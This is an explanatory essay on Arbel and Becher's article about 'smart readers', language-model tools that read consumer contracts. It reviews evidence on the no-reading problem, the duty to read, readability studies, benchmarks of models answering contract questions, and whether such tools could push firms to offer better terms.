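# "Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers" (2022) by Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher: the central argument

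## The fine print nobody reads, and what the article claims about it

*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) is an article by two law professors, Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Shmuel Becher, then of Victoria University of Wellington. It concerns what should happen to consumer law once software can read contracts for people. The authors call such software a smart reader: a language-model tool that reads, explains and assesses contracts, disclosures and privacy policies for a user. Their first draft carries the date December 1, 2020, and the George Washington Law Review published the article in February 2022. Both dates precede ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so the authors worked with an earlier model, GPT-3. (Becher publishes as both Shmuel and Samuel, and citations to the article vary accordingly.)

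### The no-reading problem

A standard form contract, commonly called boilerplate or fine print, is a set of terms that a firm writes in advance and offers to every customer without negotiation. Consumers almost never read these terms before accepting them, which lawyers call the no-reading problem. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, distinguish two harms. Buyers have not really consented to terms they do not know, and competition cannot improve terms that no shopper compares.

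The evidence that people don't read the fine print is about as strong as any in this field. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009, in print 2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. One or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small portion. The software firm PC Pitstop once put a clause in its licence offering money to users who wrote in about it. Ayres and Schwartz recount that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

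Opening a page is a crude measure of reading it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people sign up for a fictitious social network and compared their actual reading time with the expected time. At a normal adult speed of 250 to 280 words a minute, the terms of service should have taken 15 to 17 minutes. Participants spent 51 seconds on average, enough to read about a twentieth of the text. The privacy policy should have taken another half hour, but 74% of participants skipped it and the rest spent 73 seconds on it. Nearly everyone agreed to both documents, and 98% missed the planted clauses, one of which required a first-born child as payment. YFile reports that people in another study by the same pair spent 81.4 seconds on the terms.

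Bakos and colleagues found much the same when they watched real shoppers, who may be more careful than people joining an invented network. Expertise doesn't seem to help either. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, cite a survey in which 57% of consumer law professors said they rarely or never read such contracts, and note that the Chief Justice of the United States has admitted to skipping the fine print too.

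Arbel and Becher's argument depends more on why people don't read contracts than on the fact that they don't. Bakos and colleagues reasoned that a licence agreement is one click away, so the effort of finding it can't be what stops people. The obstacle must be the work of reading and understanding it, which software could in principle do.

### The duty to read

Under the duty to read, courts hold people to the written terms they accept, whether or not they read them. Benoliel and Becher list three consequences: the unread terms are binding, failing to read them is no ground for voiding the contract, and it does not count as the kind of mistake that would let a court rewrite the contract.

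Knapp (2015), in *Is There a “Duty to Read”?*, points out that "duty" is a misleading word here, since nobody can sue a customer for failing to read. The rule resembles the duty to mitigate damages, under which courts treat the victim of a breach as if she had taken reasonable steps to limit her losses, whether or not she did. Courts also state the rule as a conclusive presumption that a signer knows and accepts the contents. Knapp calls this a legal fiction, meaning that judges treat a fact as true for policy reasons even where it is demonstrably false. He would rename the doctrine "a presumption of knowing assent". In practice, fraud and duress can defeat the presumption, and courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it.

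The rule goes back at least to the nineteenth century. In *Lewis v. Great Western Railway*, an English case that Ayres and Schwartz quote, a railway customer argued that terms he had signed without reading should not bind him. The Court of Exchequer unanimously disagreed, holding that someone who signs such a paper must know that he signs it for some purpose. It left room for exceptions, such as a blind man whom nobody had told what the paper contained.

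Defenders of the duty to read give an economic reason and a moral one. The economic reason is that the duty gives people an incentive to read. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin observed that if buyers could escape any term they had not seen, they would do best to see as few as possible. People who read also make better-informed purchases and have fewer disputes later, and each side can rely on the other's signature. The moral reason is that a person who could have read the contract and chose not to has taken a chance, which Ayres and Schwartz liken to assumption of risk in the law of accidents.

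Both reasons depend on the words "could have read". The duty does not require anyone actually to read, so the finding that nobody does cannot refute it by itself. The explanation for that finding is what damages the doctrine. Anyone who wanted to join Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's invented network had at least 44 minutes of reading to do. If reading takes unreasonable effort, the threat of enforcement will not induce people to do it, and blaming them afterwards makes little sense. Omri Ben-Shahar, whom Benoliel and Becher cite on this point, treats reading as a precaution that people should take when it requires little effort, but that the law should not penalise them for skipping when the effort is excessive.

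The duty may also make the terms worse. In Ayres and Schwartz's model, a firm corrects customers who expect worse terms than it offers, because it would otherwise lose sales. It has no reason to correct customers who expect better terms, because they buy more, and the duty to read lets it enforce the terms they did not expect. Ayres and Schwartz surveyed 242 Facebook users and found that many terms met or exceeded expectations, but most users were too optimistic about several others, such as the privacy of their "public" posts.

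Ayres and Schwartz propose a remedy that doesn't require consumers to read the whole contract. Large sellers would survey their customers and print the unexpectedly bad terms in a standard warning box, and courts would enforce every term that customers already expected. Ayres and Schwartz argue that people learn about deals from experience, friends and consumer reports, and that the law should stop treating the document as the only source. Their work therefore offers an alternative to the smart reader as well as a diagnosis of the problem.

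### Are the contracts actually hard to read?

Benoliel and Becher set out to test whether consumers can read what courts presume they have read. They took the sign-in-wrap contract, which users accept by signing up to a website, and collected 500 of them from the most popular US sites. To these they applied two standard formulas, Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid. Both use only the average length of sentences and the average number of syllables per word. The second converts them into a school grade:

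grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The average agreement scored about as readable as an academic journal article. Benoliel and Becher write in The Conversation's *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding* that a reader would need more than 14 years of education to understand it. Only two of the 500 agreements reached the recommended score for consumer texts, according to ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds*. Benoliel and Becher concluded that the duty to read is lopsided, since consumers must read their contracts but firms have no general duty to make them readable.

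They thank Arbel for comments in their acknowledgements. Five years later, he published a much larger study with contrary results, *The Readability of Contracts* (Arbel 2024). He analysed two million contracts from several decades and industries, and found that the median readability scores of consumer agreements were almost indistinguishable from those of daily news articles. An auto-generated summary on Arbel's GitHub site wrongly reports that he found most contracts demand a college-level reader. This contradicts the published abstract, and two law professors who reviewed the work describe the result as the abstract does.

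Arbel measured a composite of the existing readability formulas, as one of those reviewers explains (profhoffman, in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*). He computed it for contracts and for other kinds of text, including magazine articles and online news. He did not test whether anybody understood the contracts. He also has a low opinion of the formulas, which can differ by up to 4.6 school grades on the same text. A drafter could easily game them by shortening sentences. A contract with 25 words to the sentence and 1.7 syllables to the word gets a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 14.2. Splitting the same words into 15-word sentences lowers the grade to 10.3 without making any clause clearer. Shawn Bayern, reviewing a draft for Jotwell, an online journal of law reviews, stresses Arbel's distinction between text that looks understandable and text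 that people comprehend well enough to act on when a firm breaks its promise.

So the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they used different samples, scores and standards, and a contract on a famous website may well be denser than the typical consumer agreement. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) puts most platforms' terms at college level on several formulas, though Instagram, Mastodon and Pinterest come out somewhat easier on others. Arbel's doubts about the formulas weaken both results, including his own. Neither study is enough to say with confidence how much of a contract an ordinary person would understand.

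The stronger complaint is about length. The same 2026 analysis estimates that most of these documents take 20 to 40 minutes to read aloud, and Reddit's and TikTok's take longer. Profhoffman reads Arbel as saying that consumer contracts aren't particularly dense but contain a lot of text. If that is right, it weakens Benoliel and Becher's objection to the duty to read, which depended on the terms being unreadable. Reading every contract would still take an absurd amount of time, which gives people a good reason not to read them and remains an objection to the duty.

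### The argument in premises

Arbel and Becher's thesis can be set out in four steps.

1. Reading standard terms costs consumers too much, so they don't read them.
2. Much of consumer protection rests on the fact that they don't.
3. Language models cut the cost of reading.
4. That justification for protection therefore weakens, though other justifications remain.

Bakos and colleagues provide good support for the first step, but Ayres and Schwartz would qualify it. They think the evidence shows that virtually nobody wants to read contract terms, however accessible the terms are. If indifference is the obstacle, making reading easier won't get people to read. While reading still takes a lot of effort, it is hard to tell whether the effort or indifference is the obstacle, because nobody reads in either case.

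Arbel and Becher broadened the second step of their argument between draft and publication. The draft abstract, which Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper* reproduces, confined the claim to contract and consumer law. In the published version, they write of "diverse areas of law" that are "predicated on, and justified by" information barriers. This is plainly right about disclosure rules, since a requirement to print a key term in bold makes sense only if people would otherwise miss it. It also fits some rules that look quite different, because even judicial review of a contract's substance can start from the fact that nobody read it. Karl Llewellyn, whose analysis of form contracts Ayres and Schwartz treat as emblematic, wanted courts to refuse "unreasonable or indecent" terms because a buyer specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties bargained over, and gives the rest a blanket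 assent that covers only decent terms.

The third step is Arbel and Becher's claim that smart readers can simplify legal language, personalise it, interpret it and rank contracts by quality. How well the models do this is an empirical question, and the case for the claim has changed a good deal since GPT-3.

The fourth step is a limited claim. According to Stacy-Ann Elvy's November 2022 review in Jotwell, Arbel and Becher say that smart readers may soon make the no-reading justification for consumer protection obsolete, but leave intact the justifications based on other kinds of market failure. A consumer who understands a bad term may still find that every firm uses it. How much protection survives therefore depends on how much those other reasons can justify. Ayres and Schwartz would say not much, because they rely on freedom-of-contract theories under which a term binds informed, rational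 and uncoerced buyers unless it harms third parties. Anyone who thinks the law should also correct for unequal power will think those reasons justify more.

The argument strengthens the case for the duty to read, however. Easier reading removes a reason for protecting consumers, and it also removes the main objection to holding them to their signatures. Once a free app can explain a contract in a minute, it is much more plausible that the customer could have read it, and a court has less reason to hesitate before enforcing the term.

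This step is dangerous because consumers are better informed only if they use a smart reader, but their duty to read grows stronger as soon as they could have used one. If everyone had the tool and nobody used it, consumers would know no more than before and would lose their best excuse for not reading. Arbel and Becher see at least part of this problem. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, they concede that consumers may not use the tools even if they are free, and Elvy lists among the risks they identify that courts will rely too heavily on consumers' access to such apps. In the article's abstract, they warn that smart readers might lead judges and policymakers to "relax their guard prematurely". They give reasons for waiting in the essay: the models make mistakes, and firms can mislead them with carefully chosen wording,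 which the legal system is poorly equipped to detect.

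## What a smart reader does, and how well it reads

Software could read consumer contracts, in a narrow sense, before GPT-3 existed. CLAUDETTE, which Marco Lippi and colleagues presented in 2019, scans a website's terms of service and flags potentially unfair clauses, using categories from EU consumer law. Researchers have since extended the method to other languages, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes. CLAUDETTE is a classifier, so a shopper who uses it learns that a clause looks suspicious but can't ask what the clause would mean for her.

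Classifiers like this also take a lot of paid legal work, because the software learns from examples that experts have labelled by hand. Kolt (2022), in *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, cites an estimate of more than $2 million to put some 13,000 labels on about 500 contracts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made much of that work unnecessary, because users could give it a new task by typing a few examples in ordinary English. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, and it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times as many as the largest model before it. Within weeks people were using it, with no further training, to translate legal jargon and summarise a section of the US tax code. Kolt thinks its training text included many online terms of service.

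A smart reader is an app that runs on a general model of this kind. The same model can shorten a clause, answer a question about it and compare it with a competitor's version.

### The four capabilities

Arbel and Becher credit smart readers with four capabilities: simplification, personalisation, interpretation and benchmarking.

Simplification means rewriting legal language in plain and usually far fewer words. Personalisation means fitting the explanation to the reader. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, Arbel and Becher suggest one explanation for a curious teenager and another for a sophisticated adult. The article's abstract extends this to the user's "specific sociocultural identity". *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes this kind of personalisation as translating between cultures.

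There is a good case for personalisation, since the same term can be trivial to one customer and serious for another. A clause that lets a platform close accounts without notice matters much more to someone who sells through it than to someone who posts holiday photos there. Huang, August and Sundaram (2025), who present an AI reading aid for service contracts in *TermSight*, argue that contracts are unusually hard to simplify because the importance of a term depends on the reader.

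Interpretation, or construction, is explaining what a term means and answering questions about it. This is harder than simplification because a buyer usually wants to know how a clause would affect her, which often depends on law outside the contract.

Benchmarking means scoring a contract and comparing it with competitors' contracts. The user sees a score, the industry average and the names of competitors with better terms, which Arbel and Becher liken to online reviews. Of the four functions, only benchmarking gives her information about her alternatives, but it is also the hardest to check, because somebody has to decide how much a bad refund clause should count against a good privacy clause. Kolt avoided open-ended questions for a similar reason, since it is hard to say objectively which of two accurate explanations is better. His study tested yes/no answers, and Arbel and Becher's own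 follow-up tested simplification, so neither study shows whether a model's scores would be good.

### The tablet licence

Arbel and Becher's main example is a clause headed "Controlling Law and Severability" from a tablet's licence agreement. It has five provisions in 108 words.

| What the clause provides | Did the model's first answer mention it? |
| --- | --- |
| California law governs the licence | Yes |
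| California's conflict-of-law principles do not apply | No |
| The UN convention on international sales of goods does not apply | No |
| For a consumer in the UK, the law of her place of residence governs instead | Yes |
| If a court finds one provision unenforceable, the rest stays in force | No |

The first answer, in 34 words, told the buyer that California law applies, or the law of her own country if she lives in the UK. The buyer then asked what "severability" means, and the model replied, correctly, that the rest of the licence still applies if a court finds part of it unenforceable.

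Excluding the UN convention takes nothing away from an ordinary buyer, because the convention generally doesn't cover goods that people buy for personal or household use. The conflict-of-law principles might lead a court to apply another state's law instead of California's. Excluding them prevents that, which would interest few people other than a lawyer in a live dispute.

Severability is a more serious omission. Suppose a court refuses to enforce the firm's limit on its own liability. The severability sentence keeps the rest of the licence binding on the buyer, who could otherwise at least try to argue that the whole licence is unenforceable. The sentence is also a sign that some of the firm's terms might not be enforceable. Someone who saw only the model's first answer would not have learned about it. The buyer in the example did only because she asked, presumably after seeing the word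 in the clause's heading.

Both answers also leave out the clause's consequences, though they restate it accurately in simpler terms. A buyer in Ohio learns very little from reading that California law applies. She would still need someone to explain whether she has to sue in California, which this clause doesn't decide, and whether Ohio's consumer law still protects her, which is a harder question.

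The example also can't show how often GPT-3 got things right. As Kolt points out, Arbel and Becher admit in the article that "all the examples used were cherrypicked". They chose examples this way to give a sense of what later models would do. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it means reliability has to be judged from other people's tests.

### Kolt's test of GPT-3

In November 2020 Kolt collected the terms of service of the 20 most visited US websites, replacing a few sites that shared the same terms. He wrote ten yes/no questions about each document, such as whether a customer can sue Zoom in a small claims court (yes) and whether Instagram requires a real name (no). The questions were new, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. Kolt asked it each question once, along with an excerpt from the contract.

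In Kolt's test, GPT-3 answered 77% of 200 yes-or-no questions about contracts correctly, with a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. Answering "no" every time would have scored 55%. When Kolt withheld the contracts, the score fell to 60.5%, so the model was using the text. But 77% is a poor record for an adviser. If the errors were independent, a shopper who asked five questions would get five correct answers only about 27% of the time.

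An app could work around this if the model's confidence showed which answers to distrust. GPT-3 gives each possible next word a probability, and an answer with "yes" at 43% and "no" at 29% is more confident than one with "yes" at 43% and "no" at 42%. Kolt found that correct answers had higher confidence on average, and he describes the model as well calibrated. But the correlations between confidence and correctness were weak, between 0.20 and 0.26. An app that hid the low-confidence answers would probably still have shown many wrong ones.

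Kolt also found that GPT-3 did badly on certain questions about terms that favour consumers, and he suggests that it may have had an anti-consumer bias. Only 45 of the 200 questions concerned such terms, so this is tentative evidence. His other finding seems a bigger problem for smart readers. GPT-3's performance depended heavily on how he worded the question, but was "surprisingly indifferent" to variations in the contract's language. A smart reader should give two shoppers with the same worry the same answer however they phrase it, and should change its answer when the firm changes the term.

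Kolt acknowledges limits to his study. He wrote and graded the questions alone, he did not compare GPT-3 with human lawyers, and the yes/no format rules out "it depends", which is often the right answer to a legal question.

### The authors' own follow-up

In *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2023), Arbel and Becher tested the next generation of models. According to the 2023 abstract, the models shortened contracts by 66.9% and cut reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds. Another version of the abstract, which Public Citizen posted on its blog, gives the reduction in length as 49%, so the figure evidently changed between versions. Cambridge University Press published the final version as a handbook chapter in 2025.

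The details come from an auto-generated summary on Arbel's GitHub site. The site's summary of his readability study got the main finding wrong, so its account of the chapter calls for some caution, but its numbers fit the abstract. It gives average reading times of 20 minutes and 45 seconds before simplification and 6 minutes and 6 seconds after, a saving within two seconds of the one Arbel and Becher report. According to the summary, they used contracts from firms including Netflix and Google, and told models including versions of Claude and ChatGPT to use simpler language without losing information.

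According to the abstract, smart readers turn college-level texts into texts that fifth-grade students can read. In the summary's figures, only the best model reached that level. Claude-001, an early version of Anthropic's model, lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 5.6, to 5.4. The average improvement across models was 1.47 grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read despite the instruction to simplify. The original texts were also below college level, since a drop of 5.6 to 5.4 implies a starting grade of 11, which is late high school. The average improvement would bring such a text down only to about grade 9.5. Arbel himself distrusts these formulas, as his readability study showed.

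The evidence for the time saved is therefore much stronger than the evidence for improved readability. The time saved may also matter more, if length is the main reason people don't read contracts. But shortening a contract to a third of its length helps a consumer only if the shorter version keeps the important terms.

To check this, Arbel and Becher picked out 11 "traps" for unwary consumers in Spotify's terms and looked for them in simplified versions by ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude. Both versions kept most of the important information but left out different things, which suggests that a careful app could run two models and combine the results. Some of the flaws arose because the long contract had to be split into pieces, which is largely unnecessary now that current models can process a typical consumer contract whole.

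They also had GPT-4 simplify individual clauses, and here the mistakes are easier to see:

- Netflix's terms make payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". The simplified version dropped the qualification and told the customer that Netflix could not refund payments. In a place where the law requires refunds, that is false.
- In the *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause, GPT-4 left out the customer's right to complain to state and federal agencies.
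- For a clause on changes to the same newspaper's terms, it implied that the publisher could simply make them, although the original requires the publisher to communicate a change before it takes effect.
- Airbnb's privacy policy lost half its words, among them the disclosure that the company may receive a user's list of friends. The simplified version could also mislead users about their consent to background checks.
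- Amazon's clause on lost deliveries became a statement that goods "are yours once we give them to the carrier for delivery".

The Amazon sentence is accurate and easy to read, and it sounds like good news, but it means that the customer bears the loss if the parcel never arrives. No readability formula would detect this mismatch.

In the Netflix case and both newspaper cases, the summaries left out words that protected the consumer. This may be because firms write these contracts, so the main statement in a clause usually favours the firm. Protections for the customer tend to sit in exceptions or qualifying phrases, which a summary is most likely to cut. Kolt's evidence of anti-consumer bias is consistent with this explanation. However, a few hand-picked clauses can't establish a pattern, and the Airbnb summary erred in the other direction by making the firm's practices look milder than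 they are. The summary in the tablet example also kept the exception for UK consumers.

Arbel and Becher accept that such errors stop smart readers from replacing lawyers. They reply that nobody hires a lawyer to sign up for Netflix, so the fair comparison is with not reading at all. This is a strong point, but some errors can leave people worse off than not reading. A customer who knows she hasn't read the refund policy may ask about it, but if she relies on an app's mistaken summary that refunds are impossible, she may give up money the law entitles her to.

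### What newer models have changed

Kolt's questions later went into LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, so newer models have been tested on much the same questions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LegalDrill* that GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, both answered 98% of the consumer contract questions correctly. At that rate, a shopper who asked five questions would get all correct answers about 90% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-3.

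Small models have improved as well. A version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, scored 79% with no special training. After Li and colleagues trained it on worked answers from a larger model, it reached 94% to 96%. A model that small can run on the user's own device, which would suit people who don't want to send their documents to an AI company.

The 98% figure may overstate how well the models read. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training, a problem Kolt avoided by writing new questions. A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. When Li and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning behind the answers, GPT-4o's score on the consumer questions fell to 81% and Qwen3-30B's to 92%. These scores are arguably more relevant, since a smart reader's main product is the explanation. The models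 also did worse on LegalBench's privacy task, which asks whether a description matches a clause in a privacy policy. GPT-4o scored 67% and Qwen3-30B 83%.

Stronger models have come out since then. Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) on October 13, 2026, with 88.56% across the whole collection. That score covers a wide range of legal tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 98% for consumer contracts and doesn't show that models have got worse.

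General models have not beaten the specialised tools at everything. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding unfair clauses in CLAUDETTE's data. Older, much smaller models trained fully on the task did best overall. GPT-4o and o3-mini, working from instructions alone, caught most of the unfair clauses but still came out behind overall, presumably because they raised more false alarms. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), which tested contract review, no open-source model matched an older, specially trained one on accuracy, although several equalled or beat it on one of the other measures. Neither comparison included the best models of late 2026. For an app that only has to flag suspect clauses, a specialised classifier may still be the better choice, with a general model to explain what it finds.

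It is harder to tell whether models read the contract in front of them or fall back on what such contracts usually say. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Its researchers hid a clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and had six models pick out the missing one. The models succeeded 87% of the time overall, but only 61% of the time on indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate individually. The study tested prediction, whereas a smart reader has the easier job of explaining a clause it can see. Still, together with Kolt's finding that GPT-3 hardly responded to changes in contract language, the result gives some reason to worry about unusual terms. Consumers most need to hear about those terms because they would never guess them. A better test would be to plant a strange clause in an otherwise ordinary contract and see whether the model mentions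 it without being asked, much as Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch did with human readers and the first-born-child clause.

Unlike any of these tests, *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) studied actual consumers. Participants decided whether to consent to online services, some with an AI assistant that explained the privacy policy and marked its risks, others with the policy alone. Those with the assistant understood the main privacy practices significantly better, were more likely to recognise the high-risk services, and more often avoided consenting to practices that conflicted with preferences they had stated beforehand. This is closer to the evidence Arbel and Becher need than any readability score, and it makes the comparison they asked for, with people who have only the fine print. However, the participants were given the assistant's explanations, whereas a shopper at home would first have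 to get the app.

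## Whether smart readers would improve the terms on offer

A smart reader could help its user without changing the contract. According to Elvy's review in Jotwell, Arbel and Becher argue that smart readers may also encourage "term competition" in some markets, where firms compete on the quality of their terms as well as on price. They think this could happen even without wide adoption.

### The informed minority

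The reasoning comes from an old idea in law and economics that the buyers who know the terms, called the informed minority, may be numerous enough to make a firm improve the terms for everyone. The classic source is Schwartz and Wilde's *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). They pointed out that buyers are never perfectly informed, and complained that lawmakers relied on little more than impressions to decide when a market with partly informed buyers needed intervention.

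"Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers" argues that a free smart reader would make a contract easy to read, and that benchmarking would make it easy to compare with competitors' contracts. Some buyers would then find a term they dislike and buy elsewhere. Because the firm offers all its customers the same contract, it could win those buyers back only by improving the term for everyone, including people who never looked at it.

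Bakos and colleagues tested this theory in a study of licence agreements and found far too few readers to support it. Smart readers might raise that number.

### How many buyers would have to leave?

Suppose a firm has 1,000 buyers and earns $20 on each. A harsh term, such as a clause that makes refunds nearly impossible, would raise that to $21.

| What the firm does | What buyers do | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
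| Offers everyone the fair term | All stay | $20,000 |
| Offers everyone the harsh term | 60 leave | $19,740 |
| Offers everyone the harsh term | 40 leave | $20,160 |
| Spots the 60 and gives only them the fair term | All stay | $20,940 |

The harsh term no longer raises the seller's profit once 48 buyers leave. The break-even share of buyers leaving is the extra profit per buyer from the term divided by the profit per buyer with the term in place, here 1/21, or just under 5%. Modest use of smart readers could therefore be enough to improve the terms on offer.

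By the same formula, the argument is weaker when a harsh term is worth more to the firm. If the term were worth $5 a buyer instead of $1, the firm would keep it unless more than 200 people left. The terms that cost consumers most are often worth most to firms, so it takes the largest informed minority to make firms drop them.

A buyer who uses the tool also won't necessarily leave. The buyer has to hear about the term, mind it enough to act, and find a competitor without it. If one user in four does all this and leaves, 48 departures require 192 users, nearly a fifth of the firm's customers. If every competitor has the same clause, nobody has a reason to leave over it, however many people read it.

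Some informed buyers will stay and avoid the term instead, for example by paying on time once they learn about a late fee. If the 60 did this, the firm would earn $20 on each of them and $21 on everyone else, again making $20,940, without having to identify the 60. An informed minority therefore helps other buyers more when knowing about a term doesn't help anyone avoid it, as with a limit on the firm's liability.

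In some economic models, careful buyers even do harm. Revenue from customers who pay a hidden fee keeps the advertised price low, so when more customers avoid the fee, the advertised price rises for everyone. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market where language models played 200 renters and six sellers. The contracts included a refuelling charge and a pre-ticked add-on that renters could cancel online. Half the renters then received an AI assistant.

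An assistant with authority to cancel the add-on saved its user $13.70 per rental day when sellers could not react and $8.70 when they could. Sellers who could react raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut the fees. This is a form of term competition, since renters without an assistant also paid the add-on charge less often. But the higher daily rate cancelled out these renters' gain, and their total spending rose by about $0.40 a day, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with a forecast rise of $3.60.

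The simulation gives little support to the fear that non-users would pay for the users' savings, but it doesn't show that non-users would benefit either. Half the renters had assistants, so it also can't show whether a few percent would be enough to improve the terms on offer.

Huang and Xiao conclude that the assistants' value came from "acting, not reading". Simulated renters without an assistant read the fine print on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. That rose to 93% with an assistant's advice and 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them. Real shoppers read far less and might also ignore the advice. Still, a smart reader that tells someone to cancel by Thursday may well help more than one that explains the cancellation clause.

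### Do people ask AI about contracts?

According to the auto-generated summary of the article on Arbel's GitHub site, Arbel and Becher accept that people may ignore even a free tool, and they treat uptake as a test of why people don't read contracts. If reading takes too much time and effort, a cheap tool should attract many users. If people dislike contracts, they will probably skip a summary of the contract too, although they might glance at a score. If they believe reading is pointless because they can't change the terms, an explanation won't interest them much, but a list of competitors with better terms might.

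The test is flawed because people may also reject a tool that is bad, expensive or awkward to use. That would have been a plausible reason for low uptake in 2022, but it is much less plausible now that free chatbots can explain an ordinary contract.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use such chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In a March 2026 survey by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, 41% of people who had used AI in the past week said they had at some point asked it to summarise or analyse a long document or web page. That is about a fifth of all adults, though the documents presumably include work reports and news articles. Advice to use AI on contracts has also reached popular media. *Let AI read the fine print*, a September 2026 episode from the consumer technology site Komando.com, offers a prompt for reviewing a lease.

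None of these figures shows how many people check a contract before accepting it. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, provide closer evidence from 1,367 real chatbot conversations with legal content. Only 19 of these, or 1.4%, were mainly requests to review an existing document, while 52% were about the user's rights and options in a particular situation. They deliberately included extra legal conversations, so their numbers can't show how often people raise legal matters, but they give an idea of what people want when they do.

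Most of that use seems to come after something has gone wrong. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, a third of them on debt, consumer or financial matters. In 77% of the posts, people had used AI to draft documents such as demand letters and court filings. People who post about their legal fights are hardly typical, but Hoffman sees the same pattern more widely in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*. Hoffman credits Arbel and Becher with seeing the technology's potential early, but thinks "the real action turns out to be post-signing, in the dispute".

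A customer in a dispute has already bought the product, so she can't take that sale to a competitor, but she can still make the harsh term less profitable. If enforcing it draws enough well-drafted complaints, the firm loses the extra dollar per buyer that the term brought in. Unlike the article's route to better terms, this one doesn't require anyone to read anything before buying.

People also use AI to choose products. Chain Store Age's *The most popular AI tool for shopping research is…* reports a survey by the coupon site CouponFollow in which 81% of US consumers said they had used AI to research a purchase. People are more cautious about letting it spend their money. Bacudo's *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (2026) reports a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON in which 68% of US adults used an AI agent every week, but 50% were uncomfortable with one using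 their card for a purchase they had requested. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Ipsos found that only 9% of AI users had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, so SEON and Ipsos probably defined "agent" differently.

The evidence suggests that the time and effort of reading only partly explain why people don't read contracts. People already have an easy-to-use smart reader, and they use it mostly where they expect to gain something, such as a better product or a refund. They seem to skip contracts more because they think reading them is pointless than because they dislike legal text, since someone who drafts a demand letter with a chatbot is willing to deal with such text. If so, benchmarking contracts may do more than simplifying them to get people to use smart readers.

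### An assistant that shops for the user

Buyers might not need to care about contracts if the assistant that picks the product also checks the terms. In *Is Generative AI the Algorithmic Consumer We Are Waiting For?* (2024), Gal and Zac consider how far language models could do this. An algorithmic consumer, a concept Gal developed with Niva Elkin-Koren in 2017, is software that handles some or all of a purchase in the consumer's interest. Gal and Zac call a chatbot a "truncated" version because it searches and recommends but leaves the decision to the user.

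Such an assistant could make terms easier to compare, help people overcome their biases and combine many buyers into a group with bargaining power. In the invented example, an assistant that served 500 of the 1,000 buyers and steered them all away from the harsh term would cut the firm's profit to $10,500. The assistant could also reject a deal on the buyer's behalf. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* predicts cheap agents that automatically turn down objectionable privacy terms. Even users who never think about privacy would then count towards the informed minority.

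Gal and Zac are doubtful, however, because a language model learns which answers are most common. It therefore tends to recommend the washing machine that most websites have praised over the years and to overlook a newer one that has only begun to get good reviews. This would be a serious problem for competition over contract terms, which depends on rewarding firms that have just improved theirs. Models that search the web may do better, but only if they look at the current terms.

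They worry less about invented answers, because a buyer will find out that a product doesn't exist when she tries to buy it. That reasoning doesn't apply to contracts, because a buyer may not discover that her assistant invented a refund right until she needs the refund.

The company behind the assistant may also favour its own interests, which Gal and Zac call self-preferencing. Advertising makes this more likely. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* describes research from the University of Washington and Princeton that casts doubt on whether such assistants act in the user's interest. OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT prompted the research.

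Even a loyal assistant needs access to the firms it deals with. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes how Twitter ended free access for Block Party, an app that helped users block harassers, and how other consumer tools met similar legal or technical barriers. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, when sellers required renters to cancel the add-on by phone, the assisted renters' success rate fell to 13%.

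### When the firm knows who is reading

In the last row of the table, the firm makes $940 more than it would by treating everyone fairly. It keeps the careful buyers, and the other 940 buyers lose the protection the careful ones would have given them. Elvy reports that Arbel and Becher foresee that firms could do this by offering better terms to people they expect to use smart readers and compare offers, and worse terms to the rest.

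The firm would first have to identify the users. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot leaves no obvious sign on the seller's website, but firms can make guesses from past behaviour. According to the auto-generated summary of an earlier article by Arbel and Shapira (2020), sellers use data to identify and neutralise "nudniks", the few persistent complainers whose efforts benefit other customers. Huang and Xiao's finding about non-users doesn't cover firms that can identify users, because the sellers in their paper could not see who had an assistant.

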